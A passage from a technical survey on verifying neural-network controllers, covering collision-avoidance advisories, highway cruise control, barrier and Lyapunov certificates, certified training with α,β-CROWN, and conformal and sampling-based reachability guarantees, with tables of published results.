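The envelope and its invariant come from a dL proof that Jeannin and colleagues published in 2017. Teuber and colleagues checked all inputs with an intruder in level flight, a height difference of up to 8,000 ft, a vertical speed of up to 100 ft/s, and 6 to 40 seconds until a possible collision. The queries contained up to 112 different inequalities.

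| Previous advisory | Result | Hours | Counterexample regions | Hours to the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 | – | – |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 | – | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 | 0.04 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 | 0.08 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 | 0.97 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 | 0.36 |
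| Strengthen descent to 2,500 | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 | 1.39 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 | 0.53 |

In one counterexample, the pilot is following an advisory to climb when the network reverses it and advises a descent. Six seconds later, the aircraft have a near mid-air collision that a different advisory would have avoided.

For "do not climb", the linear approximations alone produced false violations, and the proof succeeded only because Z3 could rule them out. The two positive results do not cover "clear of conflict" advisories, and a partial search with climbing or descending intruders found violations for these two networks as well. The network in use also changes whenever the advisory changes, so if a safe network advises a descent, one of the unsafe networks runs next. The two proofs therefore do not show that a whole encounter is safe.

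### Broken conditions without collisions

A network can violate the condition without ever causing a collision, because the condition assumes the worst behaviour the model allows, such as a lead car that brakes as hard as it can. The invariant may also contain states that the system never enters under this network.

Prebet and colleagues' simulations of highway networks show how much the other driver's behavior matters. They enumerated the regions in which two networks violate the condition, then started simulations from those regions. The lead car followed the simulator's usual driver model in one set of simulations and made an emergency stop in the other.

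| Network | Hours | Counterexample regions | Crashes, usual driver | Crashes, emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 3.6 | 14,917 | 538 | 3,593 |
| Training with frequent emergency stops | 1.9 | 11,059 | 4,852 | 8,713 |

With standard training, most violations did not lead to a crash in these simulations. But ordinary testing would also have been misleading, because the network trained with emergency stops had no crashes in 1,000 test runs with a braking lead car, yet crashed thousands of times when the simulations started from its counterexample regions. Teuber and colleagues found a similar problem with an airship controller. It flew 30,000 steps in random wind without a crash, but N³V found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of its input space. Only rare sequences of gusts would expose these actions.

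Some of the highway crashes came from the simulator's use of Euler integration. In 221 cases, the car crashed even with full braking, which the control proof rules out. These crashes disappeared with smaller time steps, but most of the crashes caused by the network's own actions remained.

The control proof remains useful when a network fails verification. A monitor can check each action against the same condition while the car is driving and brake if the action violates it. When the lead car made emergency stops, the network with standard training crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs that started inside the invariant, but it never crashed with the monitor.

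### The cost of the control proof

KeYmaera X checked each of Prebet and colleagues' proofs in under two minutes. Most of the work is done by people, who have to model the plant and find an envelope and an invariant. Engineers can reuse the result whenever they retrain the network, but only while the model fits the system. For example, the highway simulator's default "brake" command lowers a target speed by 5 m/s. A car driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s therefore speeds up when it "brakes", because its new target is 15 m/s. Prebet and colleagues had to train new networks whose commands matched the model.

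The model also treats the network's arithmetic as exact. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) extends the approach to allow for errors in sensing, computation and actuation.

Other work tries to automate the control proof. The tool in *CESAR* (2023) starts from a controller whose conditions are left blank, and fills in those conditions and the invariant. For a train that must stop before a given point, it finds that braking is always safe and that accelerating is safe only if enough track remains. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) asks a language model for a safe strategy and translates it into formal constraints. The prompt allows the strategy to depend on special starting conditions, so the proof may cover fewer initial states than an engineer needs.

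## Invariants found by training

People supplied the invariants for the maze and for cruise control, but training can also find invariants. The procedure trains the controller together with a second network, the certificate, which assigns a number to every state. The states whose numbers lie on the correct side of a threshold form a candidate invariant, which a verifier then checks.

### Barrier certificates and Lyapunov functions

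A barrier certificate is a function h that must satisfy three conditions when the system moves in discrete steps:

1. h(x) ≥ 0 for every initial state x;
2. h(x) < 0 for every unsafe state x;
3. if h(x) ≥ 0 and x → x′, then h(x′) ≥ 0.

The set where h ≥ 0 is therefore an inductive invariant that proves safety.

A Lyapunov function V is a measure of how far the system is from rest. It belongs to an equilibrium x*, a state in which the controller should hold the system, and it must satisfy two conditions:

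- V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other state;
- V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for some constant κ between 0 and 1.

For any threshold ρ > 0, a step from a state with V < ρ leads to another state with V < ρ. The set {V < ρ} is therefore an inductive invariant for all initial states inside it, and the system is safe from those states if the set contains no unsafe state. Since V shrinks towards zero, the state also converges to x*. The region of attraction is the set of all initial states from which the system converges to x*.

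For the system x′ = 0.5x with V = x², one step reduces V to 0.25x². The decrease is 0.75x², so κ = 0.75 works. If the system starts in [−1, 1] and is unsafe outside [−1.5, 1.5], the set {V ≤ c} proves safety for any c from 1 to 2.25. The function h = 1 − x² is a barrier certificate for the same system.

A system can be safe without having a Lyapunov function V. Under the rule x′ = −x, where x′ is the next state, the system alternates between x and −x. The barrier h = 1 − x² still works, but V cannot fall at every step because the state returns to its starting point after two steps.

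### The training loop

The usual procedure is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS:

1. Draw states from the region of interest, and train the controller and certificate with a penalty for every state that violates a condition.
2. Search the region for further violations. A fast way is to start from many random states and follow the gradient towards larger violations.
3. Add any violating states to the training data and train again.
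4. If the search finds none, run a verifier on the whole region. Stop if it proves the conditions. If it returns a violation, go back to step 3.

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "falsification" for a search for violations. Such a search can find errors, but failing to find any does not guarantee that none exist.

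A training loss of zero doesn't guarantee that an invariant holds, because the loss covers only the sampled states. Suppose a trained controller halves the state x everywhere in [−1, 1] except on a strip 0.001 wide, where it sends x far outside the interval. A thousand uniformly random samples have about a 61% chance of all missing the strip, in which case the loss is zero.

The loss can also be zero for a useless certificate. If V is large everywhere, hardly any state satisfies V < ρ, so the certificate's conditions apply almost nowhere. The loss therefore needs an extra term that rewards a large region where V < ρ.

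### One graph for plant, controller and certificate

The verifier has to bound V(x′) − V(x), which involves the plant, the controller and two evaluations of the certificate V. In their 2026 tutorial on α,β-CROWN, Li and colleagues write this as one computation graph, built from simple operations such as additions, multiplications and ReLUs. The state x goes into the controller, the controller's command and x go into the plant's rule, and the new state x′ goes into V. The old state x also goes directly into a second copy of V, and the last operation subtracts V(x) from V(x′).

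As in DeepPoly, substituting linear bounds backwards preserves the link between V(x) and V(x′). For x′ = 0.5x and V = x² on the piece [0.5, 1], intervals give V(x) ≥ 0.25 and V(x′) ≤ 0.25, which does not prove that V falls. Linear bounds give

V(x) ≥ 1.5x − 0.5625 and V(x′) ≤ 0.375x − 0.125.

The fall in V is therefore at least 1.125x − 0.4375, which is at least 0.125 on this piece. The true minimum is 0.1875.

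α,β-CROWN combines these bounds with branch and bound, and handles tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. For systems in continuous time, where the condition concerns the rate at which V changes, it adds operations to the graph that compute the gradient of V.

Three of the tutorial's examples use systems with two state variables. The discrete-time stability example limits each variable to between −2 and 2 and sets κ = 0.1. Another example bounds one step of a system from [−1, 1]², with a time limit of 30 seconds. A third covers the Van der Pol oscillator, which oscillates on its own unless a controller damps it. The tutorial is a programming guide and reports no measured times, but verification took 3.9 seconds in the experiment behind the oscillator example.

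### The edge of the box and the equilibrium

α,β-CROWN checks conditions over a box, while the invariant {V < ρ} is usually curved and may extend beyond the box. Suppose the box is [−1, 1]² and V = x² + 0.01y². A step from (0.6, 0.9) to (0.3, 1.5) lowers V from 0.37 to 0.11, but it ends outside the box, where nobody has checked the conditions. The verifier therefore has to prove, for every x in the box, that one of two things holds:

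- V(x) ≥ ρ, so x is outside the candidate; or
- V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and x′ is in the box.

The part of {V < ρ} inside the box is then an inductive invariant. The tutorial's first stability example checks only that V decreases, which does not by itself prove that states stay in the box.

A different problem arises at the equilibrium x*, where V cannot fall. Close to x*, the fall is smaller than the error in the bounds. For x′ = 0.5x on the piece [0, w], the linear bounds prove only that the fall is at least −w²/4. This is negative for every w > 0, so splitting the piece never completes the proof.

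One remedy is to tolerate a small rise in V. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the piece passes once w is below 0.002. The tutorial uses this tolerance with κ = 0.1, so the check proves V(x′) < 0.9V(x) + 10⁻⁶. Applying this bound repeatedly guarantees that V falls to about 10⁻⁵ but no further, so the system provably comes close to the equilibrium but may not reach it.

The other remedy is to leave out a small set around x*. For continuous time, the tutorial uses two thresholds, c₁ < c₂, and checks that V decreases wherever its value is between them. The motion also must not point out of the box where the set {V ≤ c₂} touches its edge. Every run that starts in {V ≤ c₂} then enters {V ≤ c₁} in finite time and stays there.

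The controller must also give the right command at x*, or the plant will not stay there. A simple way to ensure this is to subtract the network's output at x* and add the correct command. Similarly, for a network N with any weights, |N(x) − N(x*)| plus a small multiple of the distance to x* is zero at x* and positive elsewhere.

### Training on bounds instead of points

CEGIS often produces networks that are hard to verify. For example, a network can compute 0.5x directly or as the difference between two large terms that almost cancel. Both versions give the same results on every sample, but the bounds for the second are much looser.

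In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) train on the verifier's bounds. Their training data are small boxes that together cover the whole region. For each box, the loss includes the largest violation that the linear bounds allow anywhere in that box. These bounds are differentiable, so gradient descent can tighten them. After each round, the procedure splits the boxes that still fail. When training ends, α,β-CROWN continues from the same boxes.

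The comparison is with a CEGIS method that Yang and colleagues published in 2024. "Partial measurements" means that the controller has to estimate part of the state, and the estimation errors count as extra state variables. The shares follow from the region sizes that Shi and colleagues report:

| System | State variables | CEGIS, share of box proved | CEGIS, proof time | Certified training, share of box proved | Certified training, proof time |
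|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum, large torque | 2 | 42% | 33 s | 88% | 1.8 s |
| Path tracking, large torque | 2 | 51% | 39 s | 58% | 3.0 s |
| Inverted pendulum, partial measurements | 4 | 27% | 94 s | 52% | 5.3 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | – | – | 8.4% | 2.7 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 0.06% | 1.1 h | 1.0% | 49 s |
| Planar quadrotor, partial measurements | 8 | 0.0007% | 8.9 h | 0.11% | 0.8 h |

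Training took between 2 minutes and 2 hours. For the last system, α,β-CROWN examined 2.7 billion pieces. Without the boxes from training, it had not finished after 12 hours.

The percentages are small partly because the systems have many dimensions. A six-dimensional box with sides 46% as long as another's has about 1% of its volume. Similarly, the 164-fold gain on the last system is less than a doubling in each dimension. Still, most states in the quadrotor's box have no guarantee.

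### Stabilising controllers in continuous time

The certified region also depends on the states used for training. If all of them lie outside the current region of attraction, training tends to shrink the region, and if all of them lie inside, nothing in training pushes the region to grow. Random sampling rarely gives a good mixture of the two, because the region may occupy a tiny part of the sampled box.

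Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, address this with a special Lyapunov function due to Zubov. It adds up the system's distance from the equilibrium over a whole run and compresses the total into the range from 0 to 1. The total is infinite if the run never settles, so the function reaches 1 exactly at the edge of the true region of attraction. For example, the system ẋ = −x + x³ returns to 0 from any starting point between −1 and 1. One of its Zubov functions is

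W = x²/(2 − x²),

which rises from 0 at the equilibrium to 1 at x = ±1.

The first training stage approximates such a function and samples states from both sides of its edge. It also enlarges the training box when simulated runs leave the box and still converge. The second stage is CEGIS. Verification uses the two-threshold condition. If α,β-CROWN finds a violation near a threshold, the verification procedure moves that threshold and keeps the pieces it has already proved.

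These are some of the verification times, compared with dReal, an SMT solver for nonlinear arithmetic:

| System | State variables | What α,β-CROWN proved | α,β-CROWN | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol | 2 | convergence | 3.9 s | 10.9 h |
| Inverted pendulum, small torque | 2 | convergence | 3.9 s | 28 min |
| Path tracking, large torque | 2 | convergence | 3.8 s | 114 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | convergence | 21 h | no result |
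| Planar quadrotor | 6 | invariance of a smaller set | 58 h | – |

Convergence here means entering the small set around the equilibrium. For the quadrotor, α,β-CROWN checked only a thin band at the edge of the set {V ≤ 0.2}, which is enough to show that no run leaves the set.

Li and colleagues claim regions up to 150,000 times as large as those from earlier methods. That figure is for the quadrotor, where a gradient search of the full region found no violation, but there is no proof for the full region. Among the systems with a full proof, the largest gain is about 330-fold, for the cart-pole, and the regions for the two-variable systems are 2 to 6 times as large. These comparisons are not exact because the earlier methods used discrete-time plants.

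Tests of the separate stages show that sampling can miss violations. After the first stage alone, every sampled run of the cart-pole and the quadrotor converged, yet a gradient search still found violations. CEGIS without the first stage never succeeded on either system. On a quadrotor with 12 state variables, more than a million sampled runs converged after the full method, but a longer search could still find violations.

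Success can also depend on the random starting weights. When Li and colleagues ran Shi and colleagues' method five times on each system, it succeeded once on the cart-pole and twice on the pendulum with small torque. A run can fail even when a certificate exists, because the network is too small to represent one, training gets stuck, or the verifier's bounds are too loose.

### Fixing the invariant and training the controller

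In the maze, the controller was fixed and the candidate had to suit it. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2024), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, instead choose a polytope first and train the controller until the polytope is invariant.

In continuous time, a state can leave a polytope only through one of its faces, so it is enough to prove that the motion on each face does not point outwards. The verifier does not have to examine the interior. The difficulty is to choose a suitable polytope, as an object with position p and velocity v shows:

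ṗ = v, v̇ = u

No controller can make the box |p| ≤ 1, |v| ≤ 1 invariant. At the corner p = 1, v = 1, the position is increasing, and the force u cannot change the velocity instantly. Adding the condition |p + v| ≤ 1 cuts off this corner and the opposite one. With the controller u = −2p − 3v, the remaining hexagon is invariant:

- On the face p = 1, the new condition gives v ≤ 0, so p does not increase.
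- On the face v = 1, it gives p ≤ 0. Since p ≥ −1, the rate v̇ = −2p − 3 is at most −1.
- On the face p + v = 1, the sum changes at the rate v − 2p − 3v = −2.

The other three faces follow by symmetry.

To automate this, Harapanahalli and Coogan treat p + v as a third variable. The hexagon becomes part of a three-dimensional box, and a tool can bound the motion on each of the box's six faces. The tool uses the known relation between the variables to discard impossible combinations, such as p = 1 with v = 1. Training penalises any bound with the wrong sign. Once all the signs are right, the bounds prove that the hexagon is invariant, without splitting or a separate verification run.

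The method scales much better than the Lyapunov searches. Its largest test is a platoon of 28 vehicles that share one network, with 56 state variables and a disturbance of up to 10% in each vehicle's acceleration. Setup took 8 minutes and training took 17 minutes. With four vehicles, setup and training took 43 seconds in total. Each condition in the polytope concerns only one vehicle's position and velocity, which probably makes the problem easier than a typical 56-dimensional one.

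The method is less precise than FI-ODE, however. For a segway with three state variables and 2% uncertainty in each physical parameter, training took 11 seconds after 139 seconds of setup. FI-ODE took 2,758 seconds but certified a region about 100 times as large. Harapanahalli and Coogan suspect that FI-ODE certifies a larger region because its training also shapes the invariant, while their polytope stays fixed.

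Their proofs assume that the controller adjusts its command continuously, so they do not cover sample-and-hold control.

### Rounded arithmetic

These proofs also treat the controller's arithmetic as exact, but the controller rounds when it runs. The proof must therefore allow for the difference between the exact command and the rounded one. The certificate needs no such allowance during operation because only the controller has to run.

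A margin in the conditions can absorb this difference. Suppose each step of x′ = 0.5x has an error of at most δ. From [−1, 1], the next state is at most 0.5 + δ away from zero, so the interval remains invariant for any δ up to 0.5. Even a small error can prevent convergence to zero, because the state may stop getting closer once it is within 2δ. The hexagon also has a margin and stays invariant if the command is wrong by up to 1. The barrier h = 1 − x² for x′ = −x has no margin, so the smallest outward error at x = 1 takes the state outside.

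The tutorial by Li and colleagues gives a condition for disturbances that can also cover rounding. If the error adds at most e to V in each step, so that V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + e, then the set {V ≤ ρ} remains invariant as long as e ≤ κρ and the step stays in the box. With κ = 0.1 and ρ = 1, the error may increase V by at most 0.1 per step. Rounding errors are usually millions of times smaller, but a proof needs a guaranteed limit, as shown by the networks that Szász and colleagues built.

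The verifier, α,β-CROWN, also rounds, because it computes its bounds with ordinary floating-point arithmetic on a graphics processor. It could therefore accept a piece whose true bound lies just on the wrong side of zero, and one such piece among 2.7 billion would leave a gap in the proof. A verifier can prevent this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, or by requiring a margin larger than its maximum rounding error.

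## Controllers in surroundings with unknown dynamics

For a drone with a damaged rotor or a car on a wet road, there may be no reliable model of the dynamics, only recordings of earlier runs. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) train a network on such recordings to imitate the system, measure its prediction error, and check safety with that error added. The resulting guarantee holds only with a stated probability.

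### What recordings alone cannot show

Suppose an engineer records 1,000 steps of an unknown plant, each of which halves the state. The rule x′ = 0.5x fits all the recordings, but so does a rule that halves the state at the 1,000 recorded points and sends one other point to x = 100. Only the first rule is safe, and no algorithm can determine from the recordings which rule the plant follows. More recordings do not solve the problem, since any finite number leaves other states untested. If the plant is random, even a recorded state may have outcomes that have not occurred yet.

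A guarantee therefore needs an assumption from outside the data. If the engineer knows a bound on the difference between the model and the plant, they can treat it as a bounded disturbance, as in the noisy maze, and the proof still covers the worst case.

Another such assumption is that the dynamics have a known Lipschitz constant L, meaning that two states at distance r have successors at most L·r apart. This rules out the isolated jump to 100. Suppose L = 1.2 and the recordings start from a grid of states 0.1 apart. Every state is within 0.05 of a grid point, so its successor is within 1.2 × 0.05 = 0.06 of a recorded successor.

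The error accumulates when the engineer predicts many steps ahead. An error e before a step can become 1.2e + 0.06 after it, so the error can reach 1.56 after ten steps. Checking a candidate invariant avoids this because it covers only one step. If the recorded successors of the 21 grid points in [−1, 1] all lie in [−0.5, 0.5], then every state in [−1, 1] has a successor in [−0.56, 0.56]. So [−1, 1] is an inductive invariant, and the 21 recordings are enough to prove that a state starting there never leaves.

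The grid can become impractically large. A d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 needs about 10^d points, or about a trillion for the quadrotor's twelve variables. The constant L also has to come from outside the data, such as from physics, because the steepest change in the recordings gives only a lower bound on L.

Random sampling needs neither a grid nor a Lipschitz constant. If 1,000 runs from randomly drawn initial states are all safe, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of such runs are unsafe. This holds in any number of dimensions if future runs come from the same distribution. However, the result bounds only how often failures occur. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026) points out that a set containing almost all the probability can still miss a distant part of the reachable set.

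They ask how many random runs it takes to locate the reachable set itself to within a distance r. Their assumptions are favourable: a continuous-time plant whose rate of change has Lipschitz constant L, an initial set without thin spikes, and sampling that neglects no part of it. Even so, every estimator has a probability above δ of failing on some such system if the number of runs is below

e^(nLT) · Rⁿ / (2ⁿ⁺¹ · rⁿ) · ln(1/(2δ))

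Here n is the number of state variables, T is the time limit, and R is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the initial set. The proof constructs two systems whose reachable sets differ by more than 2r but whose samples are hard to tell apart. With LT = 1, R = 10r and δ = 5%, the formula gives 213 runs for two variables, 7.3 million for six and 46 trillion for twelve.

This limit applies to independent random runs. On a simulated robot arm, Liu and colleagues also tried adversarial sampling, which uses earlier results to choose new initial states. According to their fitted trends, halving the error with four state variables takes about 12 times as many runs under uniform sampling and 7 times as many under adversarial sampling. With eight variables, the factors are 65 and 23.

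### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's errors on held-out data to bound its next error, for any model and any plant. The engineer records the model's error on each of n calibration runs not used in training. If the next run comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 errors. It therefore exceeds the largest of the n recorded errors with probability at most 1/(n + 1).

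For a permitted failure rate α, the bound is the k-th smallest of the n recorded errors, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. With 19 runs and α = 5%, k is 19, so the bound is the largest error.

Safety over many steps requires a bound that holds at all of them. The simplest way to get one is a union bound, which adds up the failure probabilities of the steps. For 95% confidence over 50 steps, the bound at each step may fail with a probability of at most 0.05/50 = 0.1%. With n calibration runs, that bound is the error whose rank, counting up from the smallest, is 0.999(n + 1), rounded up. The rank cannot exceed n, so the engineer needs at least 999 runs. With exactly 999, the bound for each step is the largest calibration error at that step. The union bound holds even if errors at different steps are correlated.

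Using a single score for the whole run requires far fewer runs, because there is only one failure probability. For a 95% bound, 19 runs are enough. The score is the largest error over all 50 steps, with a fixed weight for each step so that steps with typically large errors do not dominate. Ma and colleagues test both versions, using weights from an optimisation method by Cleaveland and colleagues.

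### From a learned model to a verified horizon

Ma and colleagues call their method ReCORS. For a fixed controller, its safety check works as follows:

1. Train a network to predict the next state from the current state and command.
2. Run the real plant from random initial states. For each run, let the model predict every step from the initial state alone, and record its errors.
3. Use conformal prediction to compute a radius ηₜ for each step t, so that a whole run stays within these distances of its prediction with a probability of at least 1 − α.
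4. Draw N new initial states and predict a run from each. A state passes if no unsafe state lies within ηₜ of the prediction at any step t.
5. From the share v of states that pass, compute a lower bound on the probability that a run is safe.

Each set in step 4 surrounds a single predicted run, and its width comes from measured errors, so there is no wrapping effect. The flowpipes in the competition instead start from a whole box of initial states. If the safety condition limits each variable separately, checking it only requires comparing numbers. A verifier such as α,β-CROWN can check curved conditions.

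Ma and colleagues' theorem gives the bound in step 5 as

(v − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) · (1 − α) · (1 − δ)

The square root accounts for the random choice of the N initial states, and δ is the probability that it is too small. The tests use α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and N = 2,000. Even if every initial state passes, the bound is only 0.970 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.83.

The theorem assumes a guarantee of 1 − α for every initial state, but conformal prediction provides it only on average over initial states. Suppose half the initial states pass the check and 10% of all runs stray too far from their predictions. If all the straying runs start from states that passed, the check supports a safety probability of 0.4, less than the 0.45 obtained by multiplying 0.5 by 0.9.

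Subtracting α instead of multiplying by 1 − α repairs the argument. The factor 1 − δ can also be removed, because δ measures the risk of an unrepresentative sample and belongs in the statement of confidence. With the settings from the tests, the repaired bound is v − 0.03 − 0.1, or 0.87 if every state passes. It exceeds the published formula's result whenever that result is above 0.59, so the paper's high safety bounds probably still hold after the correction.

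### Training a controller to pass the check

ReCORS also trains the controller. Conformal prediction sorts errors, and gradient descent cannot optimise through this step. Ma and colleagues therefore train another network to predict an error bound for each state and command. Its loss penalises bounds that are wide or that contain too few of the observed errors.

The controller's loss combines the reward from ordinary reinforcement learning, the size of the predicted error bounds, and a safety term. The safety term measures the worst violation within the error bounds, over a fixed set of initial states and all steps up to the current horizon. It also penalizes runs that end closer to danger than they began. Training starts with a short horizon and extends it by one step when the predicted sets are safe and contain enough of the data, or after a fixed number of rounds.

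Each round collects new runs with the current controller and uses them to update the model of the plant. The model's loss gives more weight to variables with tight safety limits. For the cart-pole, an error in the pole's angle, which must stay within 0.2 radians, counts more than an equal error in the cart's position, which may reach 2.4 m. The predicted error bounds are used only in training, and the final check uses errors measured in 1,000 calibration runs.

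### What the experiments showed

Ma and colleagues tested ReCORS in seven simulated environments: a cart-pole, lane following, three quadrotor tasks, and two Safety-Gymnasium tasks, one in which a car must avoid hazards and one in which a two-legged runner must obey a speed limit. They compared it with five reinforcement learning methods that try to limit safety violations during training, and evaluated every controller with the same conformal check.

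On the cart-pole, none of the five other methods had a useful safety bound beyond 20 steps (1 s), while ReCORS kept a high bound through at least 50 steps (2.5 s). On two of the quadrotor tasks, RESPO and CRPO also had high bounds over long horizons, but earned almost no reward because their drones had learned to stay in place. For the two-legged runner, CRPO and another method earned more reward than ReCORS but had worse safety bounds.

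The union bound and the single score gave nearly the same results in most environments, and the union bound did better on one quadrotor task. However, the union bound cannot cover much longer horizons with this amount of data. With 1,000 calibration runs and a total failure rate of 10%, the required rank exceeds the number of runs for horizons longer than 100 steps.

The tests do not show that conformal reachability is the best way to estimate the probability of a safe run. If all 1,000 calibration runs were safe, counting them would give a safety probability of at least 99.7% with 95% confidence, without any model of the plant. The conformal bound cannot exceed 83% with the published formula or 87% with the repaired one. A smaller α would raise both limits but widen the reachable sets. Unlike the count, the sets show where the plant may be at each step, so an engineer can use them to check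 a new safety condition or train a controller.

### Checking learned reachable tubes by sampling

In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, Lin and Bansal (2023) count failures directly. Here the plant's equations are known, and the uncertain part is a learned set. A backward reachable tube contains every state from which the system will enter an unsafe set within the time limit, whatever the controller does. The standard way to compute this tube is to solve a differential equation on a grid, which becomes impractical beyond about five state variables. Bansal and Tomlin's DeepReach instead trains a network to approximate the solution.

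The network assigns each state a value, and states above a chosen threshold form the supposedly safe set. Because the network may be wrong, Lin and Bansal draw N random states from this set, simulate the learned controller from each, and count the k runs that fail. For any ε that satisfies

Σ C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, summed from i = 0 to k,

at most a share ε of the set is unsafe, with confidence 1 − β. The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if the true failure rate is ε.

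Lin and Bansal derive this result in two ways. Scenario optimization replaces infinitely many constraints with a random sample and bounds the probability that a new constraint fails. Conformal prediction ranks the sampled runs by how close they come to failure. Both methods give the same formula. Lin and Bansal also prove that split conformal prediction, the version with a separate calibration set, is in general a special case of scenario optimization.

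In the main example, which has nine state variables, three cars must avoid each other. Of 3,684,118 simulated runs, 731 failed, so with 90% confidence, at least 99.979% of the set is safe. An earlier method accepted only sets with no observed failures. Allowing some failures increased the safe volume from 0.56 to 0.81, while the guaranteed safe share fell from 99.999% to 99.974%.

Lin and Bansal then retrained the network on the results of simulated runs, with extra weight on states that it had wrongly rated as too safe. These are the largest volumes with a guaranteed safe share of 99.99%, at a confidence level that falls short of certainty by only 10⁻¹⁶:

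| System | State variables | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cars | 9 | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Rocket landing | 6 | 0.334 | 0.366 |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 6 | 0 | 0.19 |

Retraining matters most for the last system, where the original network had no set that met the target. The guarantees depend on the simulator and do not cover worst-case disturbances, which Lin and Bansal leave to future work.

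### Averages over states and calibration sets

Even with a safe share of 99.98%, the failures may cluster in one kind of encounter, and a car in such an encounter may fail often. For the three cars, retraining changed the tube most where the third car was between the other two, which suggests that the original network's errors did cluster.

Conformal bounds also hold only on average over initial states. If 5% of initial states always lead to runs outside the predicted sets and all others stay inside, a 95% guarantee holds, but it does not protect an engineer who starts the plant in one of those 5%. A guarantee for each type of initial state needs separate calibration data for that type, and a guarantee for every individual state needs an assumption such as a known Lipschitz constant.

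Standard conformal guarantees are also averages over the calibration sets that the engineer might have drawn. With 19 calibration runs and a 95% target, the resulting bound has about a 14% chance of covering less than 90% of future runs. With 1,000 runs and a 90% target, the actual coverage typically differs from the target by about one percentage point. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) notes that earlier conformal work on planning and reachability gives only this average guarantee. Lin and Bansal avoid the problem with a parameter β, which sets the confidence that the guarantee holds for the calibration set actually drawn.

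### A different controller or environment

Calibration runs describe the plant under one controller. A new controller may drive faster or turn more sharply and reach states where the model is much less accurate. After any change to the controller, the old error bounds are no longer guaranteed to hold, and the engineer needs new calibration runs. ReCORS can therefore use the data from its training rounds to improve the controller but not to certify the final version.

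*Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) reduces this dependence with a score. A new controller or initial distribution affects this score only by changing the model's error. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) deals with controllers that change repeatedly.

The environment can change while the controller stays the same. For vehicles, *When Environments Shift* (2026) gives changes in traffic density, visibility and social norms as examples. The best-known case is the difference between a simulator and the real system.

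Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, allow for a limited shift in distribution. They train a network that maps an initial state to a whole run, so errors do not accumulate from repeated predictions. NNV then computes a set that encloses the network's outputs for the entire initial set, and conformal prediction determines how much to enlarge it.

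The total variation distance τ measures how much the distribution of runs changes between the simulator and the real system. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If τ is at most 0.15, a bound that covers 95% of simulated runs covers at least 80% of real ones. To guarantee 80% in the real system, the engineer therefore calibrates for 95% in the simulator, plus a small correction for the finite sample. A 95% guarantee is impossible once τ reaches 0.05, because it would require covering 100% of simulated runs.

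For the tests, they created the "real" system by increasing the noise in the simulator. This table shows how many of its runs had errors within the bound:

| System | Increase in noise variance | Assumed limit on τ | Guarantee | With correction | Without correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 1.8 times | 0.15 | 80% | 88.6% | 70.9% |
| Quadcopter | 2.2 times | 0.25 | 70% | 80.5% | 49.6% |
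| Time-reversed Van der Pol oscillator | 1.9 times | 0.225 | 77% | 95.9% | 55.7% |

Without the correction, the bound missed its target in all three cases. But the quadcopter's computed sets contained all 10,000 test runs with or without the correction, because the method's other steps had already made the sets much larger than necessary.

Using a single score also reduces the number of calibration runs required. The quadcopter has 12 state variables and 100 steps, so the network predicts 1,200 numbers. For 99.99% coverage, an earlier version with a union bound over all 1,200 needed at least 24 million calibration runs. Hashemi and colleagues report that the single score requires 10,000.

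*PCA-DDReach* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2025), a successor by the same team, computes tighter sets. It measures errors along directions chosen by principal component analysis, which Craft also uses to choose directions. If the errors form a diagonal strip 1 long and 0.1 wide, an upright box around the strip has about six times the area of a box aligned with it. *PCA-DDReach* also divides a run into segments and trains a small network for each, which makes long runs easier to analyse. Its test systems include the 12-variable quadcopter and a powertrain with 27 state variables.

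Both versions require knowing τ. The 2024 tests used an estimate from 300,000 runs, which are easy to collect when both systems are simulations. With a physical system, an engineer who has enough real runs to estimate τ could calibrate on those runs directly, without the correction. The correction is therefore most useful when real runs are scarce and the engineer has some independent reason to trust a limit on τ.

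## Controllers that see through a camera

Engineers can describe how an aircraft taxis down a runway with simple equations. But its controller may have to rely on a neural network that estimates the aircraft's position from pictures taken by a camera on the wing. Engineers have no equation for how the aircraft's state determines those pictures.

The state in this benchmark consists of the distance p from the centreline, in metres, and the heading error θ, in degrees. The network estimates both from a grey image of 8 × 16 pixels. With p̂ and θ̂ for the estimates, the controller steers at an angle of

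φ = −0.74p̂ − 0.44θ̂

The aircraft rolls at 5 m/s and leaves the runway if p exceeds 10 m on either side.

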